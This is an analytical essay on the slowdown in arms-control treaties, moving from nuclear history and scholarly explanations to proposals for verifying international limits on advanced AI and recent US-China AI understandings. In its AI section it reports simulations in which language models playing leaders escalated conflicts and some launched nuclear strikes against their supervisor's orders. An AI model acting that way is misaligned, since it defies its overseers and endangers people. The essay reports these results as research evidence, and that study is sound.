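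The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 are by far the best argument for informal arms control. On 27 September, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw tactical nuclear weapons (those made for use on or near a battlefield) from its ships and land forces around the world. It would also destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. By that summer the United States had brought the withdrawn weapons home, and the former Soviet tactical weapons were all in Russia.

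These pledges covered many thousands of warheads, and the two governments carried out the withdrawals in less than a year. START I, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate and did not enter into force until December 1994. A treaty on tactical weapons would probably have been too slow, because the Soviet Union dissolved within three months of Bush's speech and its warheads might have remained scattered among several new states during the negotiations.

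The initiatives gave up verification for speed, and included no inspections or exchange of data. Nobody outside Russia knew how many tactical weapons it had (estimates for 1991 range from about 13,000 to 22,000), so nobody could confirm its later statement that it had cut them by three-quarters. The United States has accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. In 2023 Russia announced that it was stationing tactical weapons in Belarus, from which it had removed them in 1992. No treaty required it to give notice, because the earlier withdrawal had never been a legal obligation.

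The initiatives also depended on unusual circumstances. Both governments already wanted to remove these weapons, Bush because they had lost much of their military use and Gorbachev because he feared losing control of them. By the standard that Downs and colleagues applied to treaties, the pledges may have required little that either side did not already want to do, even though they changed a great deal in practice.

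Informal agreements do not seem to have replaced weapons treaties. If they had, there should now be more of them doing the same work. The Proliferation Security Initiative and the summits were aimed at smugglers, terrorists and smaller states, and neither limited a great power's forces. Only the 1991 initiatives did that, and they came during the busiest decade for weapons treaties rather than after it. Putin's offer to keep New START's limits is the obvious recent candidate for another such agreement, but the United States never formally answered it.

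## Explanations for the slowdown

Scholars who agree that treaty-making has slowed disagree about why, and the cause affects how long the slowdown is likely to last. A government hostile to treaties can lose power within a few years, but the number of states that have to accept a treaty is unlikely to shrink.

### Reluctant great powers

Kravik, a Norwegian diplomat, blames the great powers for the slowdown. He argues that influence has moved from the traditional powers, above all the United States and its allies, towards rising and middle-sized states. A government that no longer expects a negotiation to produce rules it likes would rather have no new rules, so it blocks the talks or steers them towards voluntary guidance. If he is right, we would expect many states to still be proposing treaties, great powers to be the ones blocking them, and new treaties to appear mainly where smaller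 states have some leverage.

States have certainly kept proposing treaties. Besides the talks on autonomous weapons and on prisoners in civil wars, Kravik examined these attempts:

| Subject | Proposal | Position in 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons in space | Russian and Chinese draft treaty, 2008 | The United States opposed it |
| Space debris | Binding rules | Voluntary guidelines since 2007 |
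| Telecommunications | Revised treaty covering the internet, 2012 | 89 of 190 states had signed, and others kept the 1988 version |
| Terrorism | General convention, under discussion since 2000 | Deadlock over armed groups in wars |
| Crimes against humanity | Convention based on a 2019 draft | Postponed twice |
| Crimes by UN staff | Convention proposed in 2006 | Hardly discussed any more |

The last three went to the UN General Assembly's legal committee, which works by consensus and had not completed a treaty since 2005.

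The evidence that great powers are to blame is more mixed. The terrorism convention stalled over whether to exempt armed groups that obey the laws of war. Many states, including members of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, wanted the exemption, and the United States and the European Union resisted it. The great powers' positions also vary by field. In cyberspace, Russia and China want new binding rules while the United States prefers to apply existing law, but on the laws of war all three have been reluctant. Kravik attributes both the disagreement and the shared reluctance to distrust and shifting power, but an explanation that fits both outcomes is hard to test. He also concedes that rivalry is probably no worse now than after the Second World War.

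Kravik was too pessimistic about a convention on crimes against humanity, as he was about the cybercrime treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly decided to hold a conference in 2028 and 2029 to negotiate the convention. Great powers sometimes make concessions, though neither treaty would limit what their armed forces may own.

Several important arms control failures came too early for shifting power to explain them. The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, and the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 and left the ABM Treaty in 2002. American power was then close to its peak. A state without an equal rival may see little reason to limit its own forces, so great strength, like relative decline, can prevent treaties. Shifting power better explains failures after 2010, when China's nuclear build-up gave the United States a reason to refuse limits that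 bound only itself and Russia.

### Why ocean treaties continued

Kravik treats the law of the sea as an exception. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave coastal states rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, which shrank the high seas by about a third. Many small countries now control large fishing grounds, so an ocean treaty can matter even if the biggest powers stay out. This gives those powers a reason to join the talks and influence the text.

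The high seas treaty shows how this leverage works. In 2011 Canada, Iceland, Japan, Russia and the United States kept diplomats from recommending a binding agreement. In 2015 Japan, Russia and the United States proposed the vaguer phrase "an international instrument", and similar wording later left the mandate on autonomous weapons open. But in the high seas talks the majority insisted on a binding treaty and got it. Kravik expected the negotiations to succeed, and the treaty is now in force.

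Kravik gives two other reasons for the exception. The major powers broadly accept the existing law of the sea, which grants them rights as well as restricting them. Ocean negotiators have also mostly avoided forums where a single state can block an agreement. Events in the Antarctic support the second reason. The commission that manages marine life there decides by consensus, and in 2025 it again failed to agree on conservation measures its members had debated for years, according to ICAS's *The Antarctic Deadlock*. Kravik expected in 2021 that states would adopt a code for deep seabed mining within a few years, but they had not done so by mid-2025.

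Small states have no comparable leverage over nuclear weapons, because a treaty among countries without them leaves every warhead in place. Even at sea, the agreement that China, Russia and the United States all signed in 2018 required little of them. It temporarily banned unregulated commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, where such fishing had not yet begun.

### Missing shocks

Another explanation is that no recent upheaval has made room for new treaties. In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry argued that states build international order mainly after major wars. A war destroys the old order and leaves the winner far stronger than other states. The winner knows that its lead will fade, while weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, so it joins institutions that limit how it can use its power, and they accept its leadership in return. Ikenberry's later essay,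 *Reflections on After Victory*, identifies 1815, 1919, 1945 and the end of the Cold War as the great postwar moments. On this account, treaties should come in bursts after such moments, with far fewer in between.

The record on weapons only partly fits the explanation that states make treaties after major conflicts between great powers, including the Cold War. States made the Washington Naval Treaty soon after the First World War and 13 weapons treaties in the 1990s. But the Baruch Plan failed right after the Second World War, and the treaties of 1963 to 1979 did not follow a war between great powers.

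Older evidence is mixed too. *Treaties in Danger?* (Armitage 2021) cites Edward Keene's count, in which governments made 20 to 30 treaties a year in the 1790s and about 200 a year by 1914. The number jumped in the 1810s, as the Napoleonic Wars ended, but it also jumped in the 1880s and 1900s, during a long peace between Europe's great powers, after steamships, railways and telegraphs had given governments more to regulate together.

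In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that institutions bind powerful states in the way it describes. The American withdrawals from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties support his doubt, at least for agreements that are easy to leave.

A near-disaster might push states toward arms control, as a war can. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, explains that leaders weigh the shared benefits of a deal against the concessions they would have to make. The Cuban missile crisis made the danger of having no deal vivid, and nothing comparable has happened since. Weisiger thinks each year without nuclear war makes this concern harder to revive. Governments also hesitate to look eager, because a rival might then demand concessions elsewhere. For example, an American official would not want to help Russia win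 in Ukraine in exchange for an arms control deal.

Agreements have often followed frightening events. The Partial Test-Ban Treaty followed the Cuban crisis, the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed India's 1974 test, and the Additional Protocol followed the discoveries in Iraq. In most cases, though, the event sped up work that had already begun. Test-ban talks had started in 1958, and Britain and the United States had proposed a partial ban two months before the Cuban crisis.

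Other scares changed little. In November 1983 some Soviet officials may have thought a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was preparation for an attack. Weisiger doubts that this or similar false alarms made governments much more willing to negotiate. A crisis could even make matters worse. For example, one over Ukraine might convince Russian leaders that nuclear threats work.

Covid-19 is the best recent test, because it killed millions of people and affected every country. In December 2021 states agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they adopted one in May 2025, but they postponed its central bargain over germ samples and vaccines. In September 2026 they were still debating which germs to cover and which laboratories and databases would take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Some delegations saw no reason to rush. That month, one of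 the agreement's original negotiators warned against delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). States now aim to finish by May 2027, more than seven years after the outbreak began (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

The pandemic got states to negotiate, but it did not resolve their conflict over what each would give up. Rich countries had the drug companies, and many poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of those companies' products.

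Manulak (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on environmental politics, argues that states can also coordinate around a prominent date. More than a third of the UN's global environmental treaties come from two short bursts in the early 1970s and early 1990s. The second centred on the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which governments timed for the twentieth anniversary of an earlier conference, although no sudden disaster had occurred. But a date is not enough when rivals do not want a deal. Russia and the United States knew from 2021 exactly when New START would expire, and they let the day pass without opening negotiations.

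### Gridlock and crowded institutions

In *Gridlock* (2013), Thomas Hale, David Held and Kevin Young argued that international cooperation is failing partly because it once worked so well. After 1945, institutions helped to keep the peace between great powers, which allowed trade and investment to grow. New countries became rich and influential, and economies came to depend on one another. This created problems that the old institutions could not handle. openDemocracy's *Gridlock*, a summary of the book's argument, describes four pathways to deadlock:

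- Growing multipolarity: more countries have to agree. In the 1940s the United States could largely write the rules of the world economy with Britain and a few other allies, but after the 2008 financial crisis it needed the G20.
- Institutional inertia: founders gave the powerful states of their day special rights to persuade them to join, as in the Security Council and the NPT. Those rights are hard to change when power shifts.
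- Harder problems: trade negotiators once dealt mainly with tariffs on manufactured goods. They now also argue about patents, food standards and labour rules, which reach deep into domestic politics.
- Fragmentation: there were 37 intergovernmental organisations in 1909, and 7,608 organisations and offshoots in 2011. Their duties overlap, and they compete for money and attention.

In *Breaking the Cycle of Gridlock*, Hale and Held later added a feedback loop. Deadlock leaves global problems unmanaged, as before the 2008 financial crisis, and the resulting harm helps nationalist politicians, who then reduce cooperation further. But they also found that great powers can still act together when at least one of them badly wants a solution and no other opposes it, as with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They warned that such successes were usually narrow and reversible, and the United States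 left the Iran deal in 2018.

In 2013 Hale, Held and Young considered climate change the clearest case of gridlock, but two years later almost every state adopted the Paris Agreement. Negotiators succeeded by letting each country set its own target for cutting emissions. Gridlock may therefore weaken agreements more often than it prevents them. The political scientist Daniel Drezner rejected much of the pessimism about global institutions. Stuenkel (2015) called this a minority view, but accepted that no international body can make up for ineffective national governments.

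Crowding could also mean that states have already made most of the treaties they need. This explanation does not fit weapons treaties well, because Russia and the United States have not replaced the agreements they have lost since 2002.

Inertia is a more convincing explanation. *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times* (Faude and Karlsrud, 2025) describes "drift", in which an organisation's rules stay the same while the world around them changes, so the rules have less effect. Members rarely update the rules because amendments usually need consensus or a very large majority. In 2024 the Security Council held a record number of meetings but passed the fewest resolutions since 1991. The NPT has a similar problem because its definition of a nuclear weapon state excludes India and Pakistan, so they could join only by disarming.

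Inertia can help explain the deadlock at the Conference on Disarmament, but not the lack of a successor to New START, because Russia and the United States do not need any organisation's permission to negotiate with each other.

### Incompatible aims

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia want to replace it with one that America does not dominate. He says they are building up their forces for that purpose and so will not accept limits meant to preserve stability. Trachtenberg favours keeping lines of communication open but warns against turning talks into negotiations. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when states need it least. The United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain, for example,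 but has no use for one.

This theory implies that states with such opposed goals cannot make meaningful treaties. One objection is that Cold War rivals disagreed just as deeply and still signed treaties. In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Western diplomats "we will bury you", and seven years later his government signed the Partial Test-Ban Treaty.

Trachtenberg answers that the Cold War treaties did not do what Americans hoped. He says US officials thought the ABM Treaty reflected a shared acceptance that neither side could defend itself, and expected it to discourage the Soviet Union from building more missiles. Instead, the greatest Soviet build-up of large missiles able to destroy American weapons came after 1972. He is making a different argument, that agreements with rivals are unwise rather than impossible. He also ignores how much the early treaties allowed, since SALT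 I left both sides free to add warheads to each missile. He mentions Russia's later violation of the INF Treaty but not the missiles the treaty eliminated.

Rivals can sign the same treaty without sharing the same goals, just as American factions with different goals supported the ABM Treaty. A deal requires only one outcome that each side prefers to having no deal.

Incompatible aims are a stronger obstacle when states disagree about their relative rank. No adjustment that preserved the naval ratio would have satisfied Japan in 1934. China similarly rejects unequal nuclear limits. Russia's behaviour fits Trachtenberg's theory less well. Three months after Trachtenberg wrote that Moscow had no interest in "mutual restraint", Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year. But the offer included no inspections, so it was a weak test of Russian intentions.

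### The technology itself

The slowdown may owe more to changes in weapons technology than to changes in politics. Governments built the first atomic bombs in secret plants, but private companies now develop much of the technology that armies want, sell it to civilians, and improve it faster than diplomats can write rules. Limits on this technology may hurt the economy, require the cooperation of firms that did not negotiate them, and be out of date before they take effect. Vaynman and Volpe argue that widespread civilian use makes inspections both more necessary and more intrusive.

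Space law provides some support for this explanation. Kravik notes that the space treaties assume states carry out almost all space activity, although companies now launch and operate many satellites. States have not made a general space treaty since 1979. Autonomous weapons have also been difficult to regulate, partly because governments disagree about whether the technology will protect civilians or endanger them.

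Technology is probably not the main cause, because states are also failing to limit old weapons that only governments own. The limits on Russian and American long-range nuclear missiles have lapsed, even though these missiles have no civilian use, their basic design is decades old, and the two countries agreed long ago on how to count them. The proposed ban on making fissile material has been stuck since the 1990s, although the technology it covers dates from the 1940s.

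Private ownership does not rule out a treaty either, as the Chemical Weapons Convention shows. The pace of technological change is a more serious difficulty. Negotiating the convention took more than a decade, which was tolerable because the main poisons were already well known. Negotiators could not take that long over a technology that changes every year, unless they defined the ban by purpose, as earlier treaties did for biological weapons and blinding lasers.

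### A cycle or a lasting decline

The best reason to expect a recovery is that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and START I in 1991, after their nuclear negotiations had broken down in 1983. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Senate never voted on SALT II. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks as new American missiles arrived in Western Europe, and the talks on long-range weapons stopped in December. An observer in 1984 could reasonably have concluded that the superpowers had lost the ability to make nuclear treaties.

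Part of this recovery began before the Soviet leadership changed. The two governments agreed in January 1985 to resume negotiations, and Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March, a day before the talks reopened. His willingness to accept inspections and unequal cuts then made a treaty much easier to reach. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did.

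One recovery does not prove that treaty-making moves in cycles. A cycle needs causes that reverse, such as a war that ends, a leader who leaves office or an arms race that becomes too expensive. The causes of a lasting decline would remain after such changes. The table shows where the two explanations predict different outcomes.

| Evidence | If it is a cycle | If the decline is lasting | Record so far |
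| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks in US-Russian nuclear talks | Negotiators soon return | Breaks grow longer | 16 months in 1983–85, nearly five years since February 2022 |
| Time between treaties limiting their nuclear forces | Similar to earlier gaps | Longer than earlier gaps | Eight and a half years from SALT II to the INF Treaty, more than 16 since New START |
| Friendlier relations | New treaties follow | Talks still fail | New START took about a year in 2009–10, but contacts in 2025–26 have not led to negotiations |
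| Treaties on other subjects | Numbers recover | Numbers stay low | The UN count has kept falling |

The current break began when the United States suspended a dialogue on future arms control after Russia invaded Ukraine. The present looks worse than 1984 did on all four measures, which is some evidence for a lasting decline. That evidence is limited because three of the measures concern a single pair of countries, and the war that interrupted their talks has not ended. States also made no major weapons treaty between 1930 and 1959, so a gap of 16 years does not rule out a recovery.

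The end of the war in Ukraine would provide a better test. If Russia and the United States then reached a new agreement within a few years, the cyclical view would look much stronger. If they had good relations but still failed to agree because neither would accept limits that excluded China, the number of powers would be the more likely cause of the slowdown.

Growth in informal cooperation would not settle whether states are losing the capacity to create treaties and institutions for catastrophic technologies. Faude and Karlsrud report that even scholars who welcome informal bodies accept that these bodies work poorly when states have strong reasons to cheat and cheating is hard to detect.

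### The value of a limit to great powers

Weisiger's comparison of costs and benefits accounts for more of the arms control record than any other explanation here. A powerful government signs a treaty when it thinks having no limit would be dangerous or expensive. Around 2000, American leaders had no equal rival and little reason to fear an arms race, and they turned down several agreements. In 1963 and 1987, leaders in both Washington and Moscow had stronger reasons to want an agreement. Today the United States wants forces that can deter Russia and China together, China is still expanding a smaller arsenal, and Russia relies on nuclear threats to discourage Western help for Ukraine. Each sees a use for weapons that a treaty might restrict.

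This explanation can easily become circular, because saying that states do not sign when they see too little benefit is close to saying that they do not sign when they do not want to. Testing it properly would require evidence of how leaders judged the benefits before they decided, such as the private papers Coe and Vaynman used for the interwar period. Few such papers are available for decisions made since 2010.

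Leaders could still change their minds quickly if an arms race became costly or a crisis frightened them. But a new treaty between Moscow and Washington would have to account for China, which is still building up its nuclear forces. In 1985, China's arsenal was small enough that the two could cut their own forces without worrying much about it.

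## Attempts to reach international agreements on advanced AI

Nuclear negotiations have stalled, but the great powers have begun to discuss limits on AI. In November 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that China and the United States should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Eleven days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction.

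*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or that people could lose control of it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that it could turn a crisis into a war. It describes an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a later study of 12 models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These models are now out of date and nothing real was at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems would behave in a military headquarters.

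### Four designs for a treaty

Most proposals try to control training, in which a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model to set its weights, the numbers that determine what it can do. Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Design | What states must do | Who checks | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency like the IAEA | Hold AI companies to common safety standards | The agency | Loss of trade in chips and AI products |
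| Joint international project | Stop advanced development everywhere else | Member governments | Members shut down rival projects |
| Limit on computing power | Keep training runs below a set size | Each side, with shared monitoring | The other side resumes training |
| Halt to superintelligence | Stop large training runs and some research | A coalition's inspectors and intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |

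In May 2023, the leaders of OpenAI suggested the first design, an international authority that would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They did not specify a penalty for breaking its rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed trade restrictions as a penalty. The proposed agency would certify countries instead of companies, and member countries would refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or buy goods made with their AI. The Montreal Protocol used similar trade measures successfully. For AI, these restrictions would put pressure on most countries, but much less on the United States, which designs the leading chips, or on China, which is building its own chip industry.

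In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single secure institution that would be the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. The United States made a similar proposal in 1946, that one agency should own all dangerous atomic plants. Looser versions, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, would pool research without banning rival projects, which would make them easier to join but would not stop a race.

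A limit on computing power would most closely resemble the old caps on warheads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how China and the United States could check compliance with such a limit, but does not cover enforcement. If one side cheated, the obvious penalty would be for the other to resume its own training. Under a harsher 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would sabotage any rival that made a bid for AI dominance. Fujimoto and Benz compare this proposal to nuclear deterrence. It needs no treaty, but a government could start a war by sabotaging an ordinary data centre that it mistook for part of such a bid.

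The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have China and the United States lead a coalition. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 took about 20 times as many operations as the upper limit. Owners of more than about 16 leading chips of that period would have to register them and keep them at monitored sites. People could keep using existing models. The draft would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build or cheating harder to detect.

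MIRI's researchers thought these rules would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if states had adopted them at once. They conceded that new methods could weaken the rules and that governments did not yet have the political will to accept them.

### Where AI resembles uranium

Designers of AI treaties focus on chips because chips are the part of AI most like uranium. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track them from the factory. A country needs thousands of them for months to train a leading model. Most of the dangerous work happens at a small number of large sites, as it does with uranium enrichment.

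The comparison no longer holds once training ends. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. A thief can copy it without removing the original, and no inspector can confirm that every copy has been deleted. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

Nuclear inspectors also know how much plutonium a first bomb takes, and the figure has barely changed in decades. The amount of computation needed to build a dangerous model is uncertain, and it falls as developers find better methods. If that amount halved every year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years to give the same protection. Each reduction would need a new agreement unless the treaty let someone lower the limit, as the Montreal Protocol does for chemicals already on its list.

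Civilian use makes monitoring more sensitive. Companies use the same chips to answer customers' questions, write software and help design drugs, so inspectors could learn trade secrets as well as military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in their "dead zone" for this reason.

Fujimoto and Benz add that advances in AI come from small laboratories and computing clusters. This is true of many new methods, but much less so of leading models, which still need enormous data centres. A limit on computing power would therefore restrict the largest projects but miss the research that makes later ones cheaper. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to close that gap, but it would require governments to police ideas, which is much harder than counting chips.

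### How inspectors could check a limit

The IAEA learned in Iraq that checking a country's declaration is different from finding what it left out. Baker and colleagues divide AI verification in the same way. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing does what its owner says, and that no large amount of computing is hidden. In practice, this would involve several steps:

1. Locate the chips. Inspectors use factory records and declarations to find out where chips went, then visit data centres to count them and install cameras.
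2. Set aside sites that could not support a large training run, for example because they have too few chips.
3. Account for the remaining chips' time. Each owner keeps a register of what its chips did and for how long.
4. Test the register. Inspectors repeat part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same result.
5. Search for hidden chips, using informants and intelligence.

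Suppose, using invented numbers, that a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations and that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A banned run would take about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of these hours, 3.6 million a month remain unexplained, and the owner would need about 19 months to finish a banned run in secret. If inspectors could account for 99%, the owner would need eight years.

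Splitting a training run between small, distant sites, which is called distributed training, could undo this work. Four sites with 5,000 chips each could finish the same run in less than five months if they worked together as efficiently as a single site. Scher and Thiergart chose 5,000 chips as an example of a site that might look too small to matter, and they treat distributed training as one of the main threats to verification.

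Inspectors could restrict the connections between chips so that groups of 128 exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions, which involves sending short texts, but could not share the much larger volume of data that training requires. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and physical access to the site.

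### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and set out six layers of verification. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance without the others. The table also includes the inspections that Scher and Thiergart describe.

| Method | What it does | Readiness | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre inspection | Counts chips and watches them with cameras | Could start immediately | Needs the host's permission |
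| Security features in chips | Record what a chip does or where it is | Unsolved technical problems | Untrusted suppliers, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips | Not ready, but some versions could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate how much work the chips did | Not ready, but could fit existing chips | Needs secure computers that both sides trust |
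| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Available soonest | Depends on how many know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Available soonest | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Uses spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Already exists | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, conclude that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon, though they also say that the vast majority of their methods need years of research. These claims are compatible because inspectors with extensive physical access could do much of what would otherwise require devices that are not yet ready. But rival states have usually refused such access. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better devices matter because they could reveal cheating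 without revealing much else, as the scanner at the Votkinsk missile plant did.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the devices. They outline a plausible answer to each problem they identified, but expect that states could evade the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such device in under two years. Fujimoto and Benz still judged in 2026 that arms control was not ready for military AI.

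Several imperfect layers of verification could work well together, but their independence matters as much as their number. If each of the six caught 30% of violations independently, together they would catch 88%. But a secret data centre full of smuggled chips might escape all three kinds of device, and informants, interviews and spies would then catch only 66% of such violations.

Even if inspectors could confirm with certainty that a company had stayed below a computing limit or passed a test, they would not know that its model was safe, because the limit or test might miss the real danger. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas inside chips that could let two countries test a model without either seeing the other's secrets, but they think existing chips may not withstand a determined government. They add that the science of testing models is at an early stage. Nuclear inspectors can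 weigh plutonium, but AI researchers do not yet agree on how to measure whether a model will cause harm.

### What China and the United States have agreed

China and the United States have discussed ways to warn each other of problems with AI, but they are not negotiating any of the four designs. On 20 September 2026 the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion. Four days later, as Xi visited Washington, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

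By the end of the visit, the two governments had nevertheless agreed to create the incident channel and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their separate statements match on these points. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, whereas Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the usual term. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

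Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments created in 1963 through a signed memorandum that specified even the cable's route. An AI channel could still be useful without such a document, for example if software from one country accidentally attacked the other's networks and each government had to decide whether the attack was deliberate. But a government might prefer not to report an incident, because doing so might reveal what its systems could do.

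Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

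After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced a second understanding, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

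AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing this pledge in two ways. One version covered "any military decisions that SI makes", while the other said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would rule out a drone that chooses its own target, but the second would allow it if a person had ordered the wider operation. The difference matters because American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding protocol on autonomous weapons that same week.

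Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions Xi's call for human control of AI but not the guardrails or the military pledge. China may have left them out because such accounts are short, but the only public evidence for either is what American officials said on television. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days later that neither government had explained how the military agreement would work.

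| Commitment | Who announced it | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | Both governments | Separate written statements |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications, September | China's foreign ministry | An agreement to sign one later |
| Exchange of testing methods, November | Bessent | An expectation, in a speech |
| Minimum guardrails, November | Trump | An interview, with no definition |
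| Human involvement in military decisions, November | Bessent | An interview, with two wordings |

Nothing in the table is a treaty, and only the first item has matching statements from both governments. The memorandum on military communications, reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), covers crises in general. At an earlier summit, in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower promise that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement.

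These are early steps, and informal agreements have sometimes mattered a great deal. In 1991, Bush and Gorbachev's promises to withdraw tactical nuclear weapons were also unsigned, but the two leaders said publicly which weapons they meant, so other governments could at least compare what they did with what they had promised. By contrast, nobody could tell whether China or the United States had broken a promise to have minimum guardrails.

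Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. Before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argued in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that they still had plenty to discuss. Events since then fit that view.

### The UN and the Manchester Compact

On the day he spoke of guardrails, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI. He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Trump wants understandings only with China and no global regulator.

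The United Nations has little influence over the United States, whose companies lead in AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and report each year on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither has the authority to control it.

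The panel could still help with measurement. States would find it easier to agree on a limit if scientists they all accepted had first agreed on which systems were dangerous. The UN's climate panel has played a similar role since 1988, but its reports have not settled how much each country should cut emissions.

Britain has proposed working through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says Burnham will seek a "Manchester Compact" under which nations agree that people must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Business Quarter, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), reported that Burnham has indicated these principles should come before a British law on AI.

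The G20 has the right members for an agreement on advanced AI, since China, Russia and the United States all belong to it. But it works by consensus, so any of them could weaken or block the text. Independent checks will probably be the hardest part, because they would require governments or companies to let outsiders examine their systems. The Council of Europe's convention on AI would be binding, but it leaves out national defence.

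### The case for a binding treaty

The main argument for a treaty is that AI safety is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government that makes its companies test their models for an extra year may fall behind one that does not. Baker and colleagues think fear of falling behind has already led American and Chinese lawmakers to retreat from stricter rules. A binding, verified limit would let each side be cautious without having to trust the other.

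Verification could also have commercial benefits. The United States restricts chip exports to whole countries because it cannot see what buyers do with the chips. Baker and colleagues argue that if it could check how the chips were used, it could allow harmless sales and still prevent military ones. Access to better chips might give China a reason to accept inspectors. The two sides could not discuss such an exchange in September because they kept export controls out of the talks.

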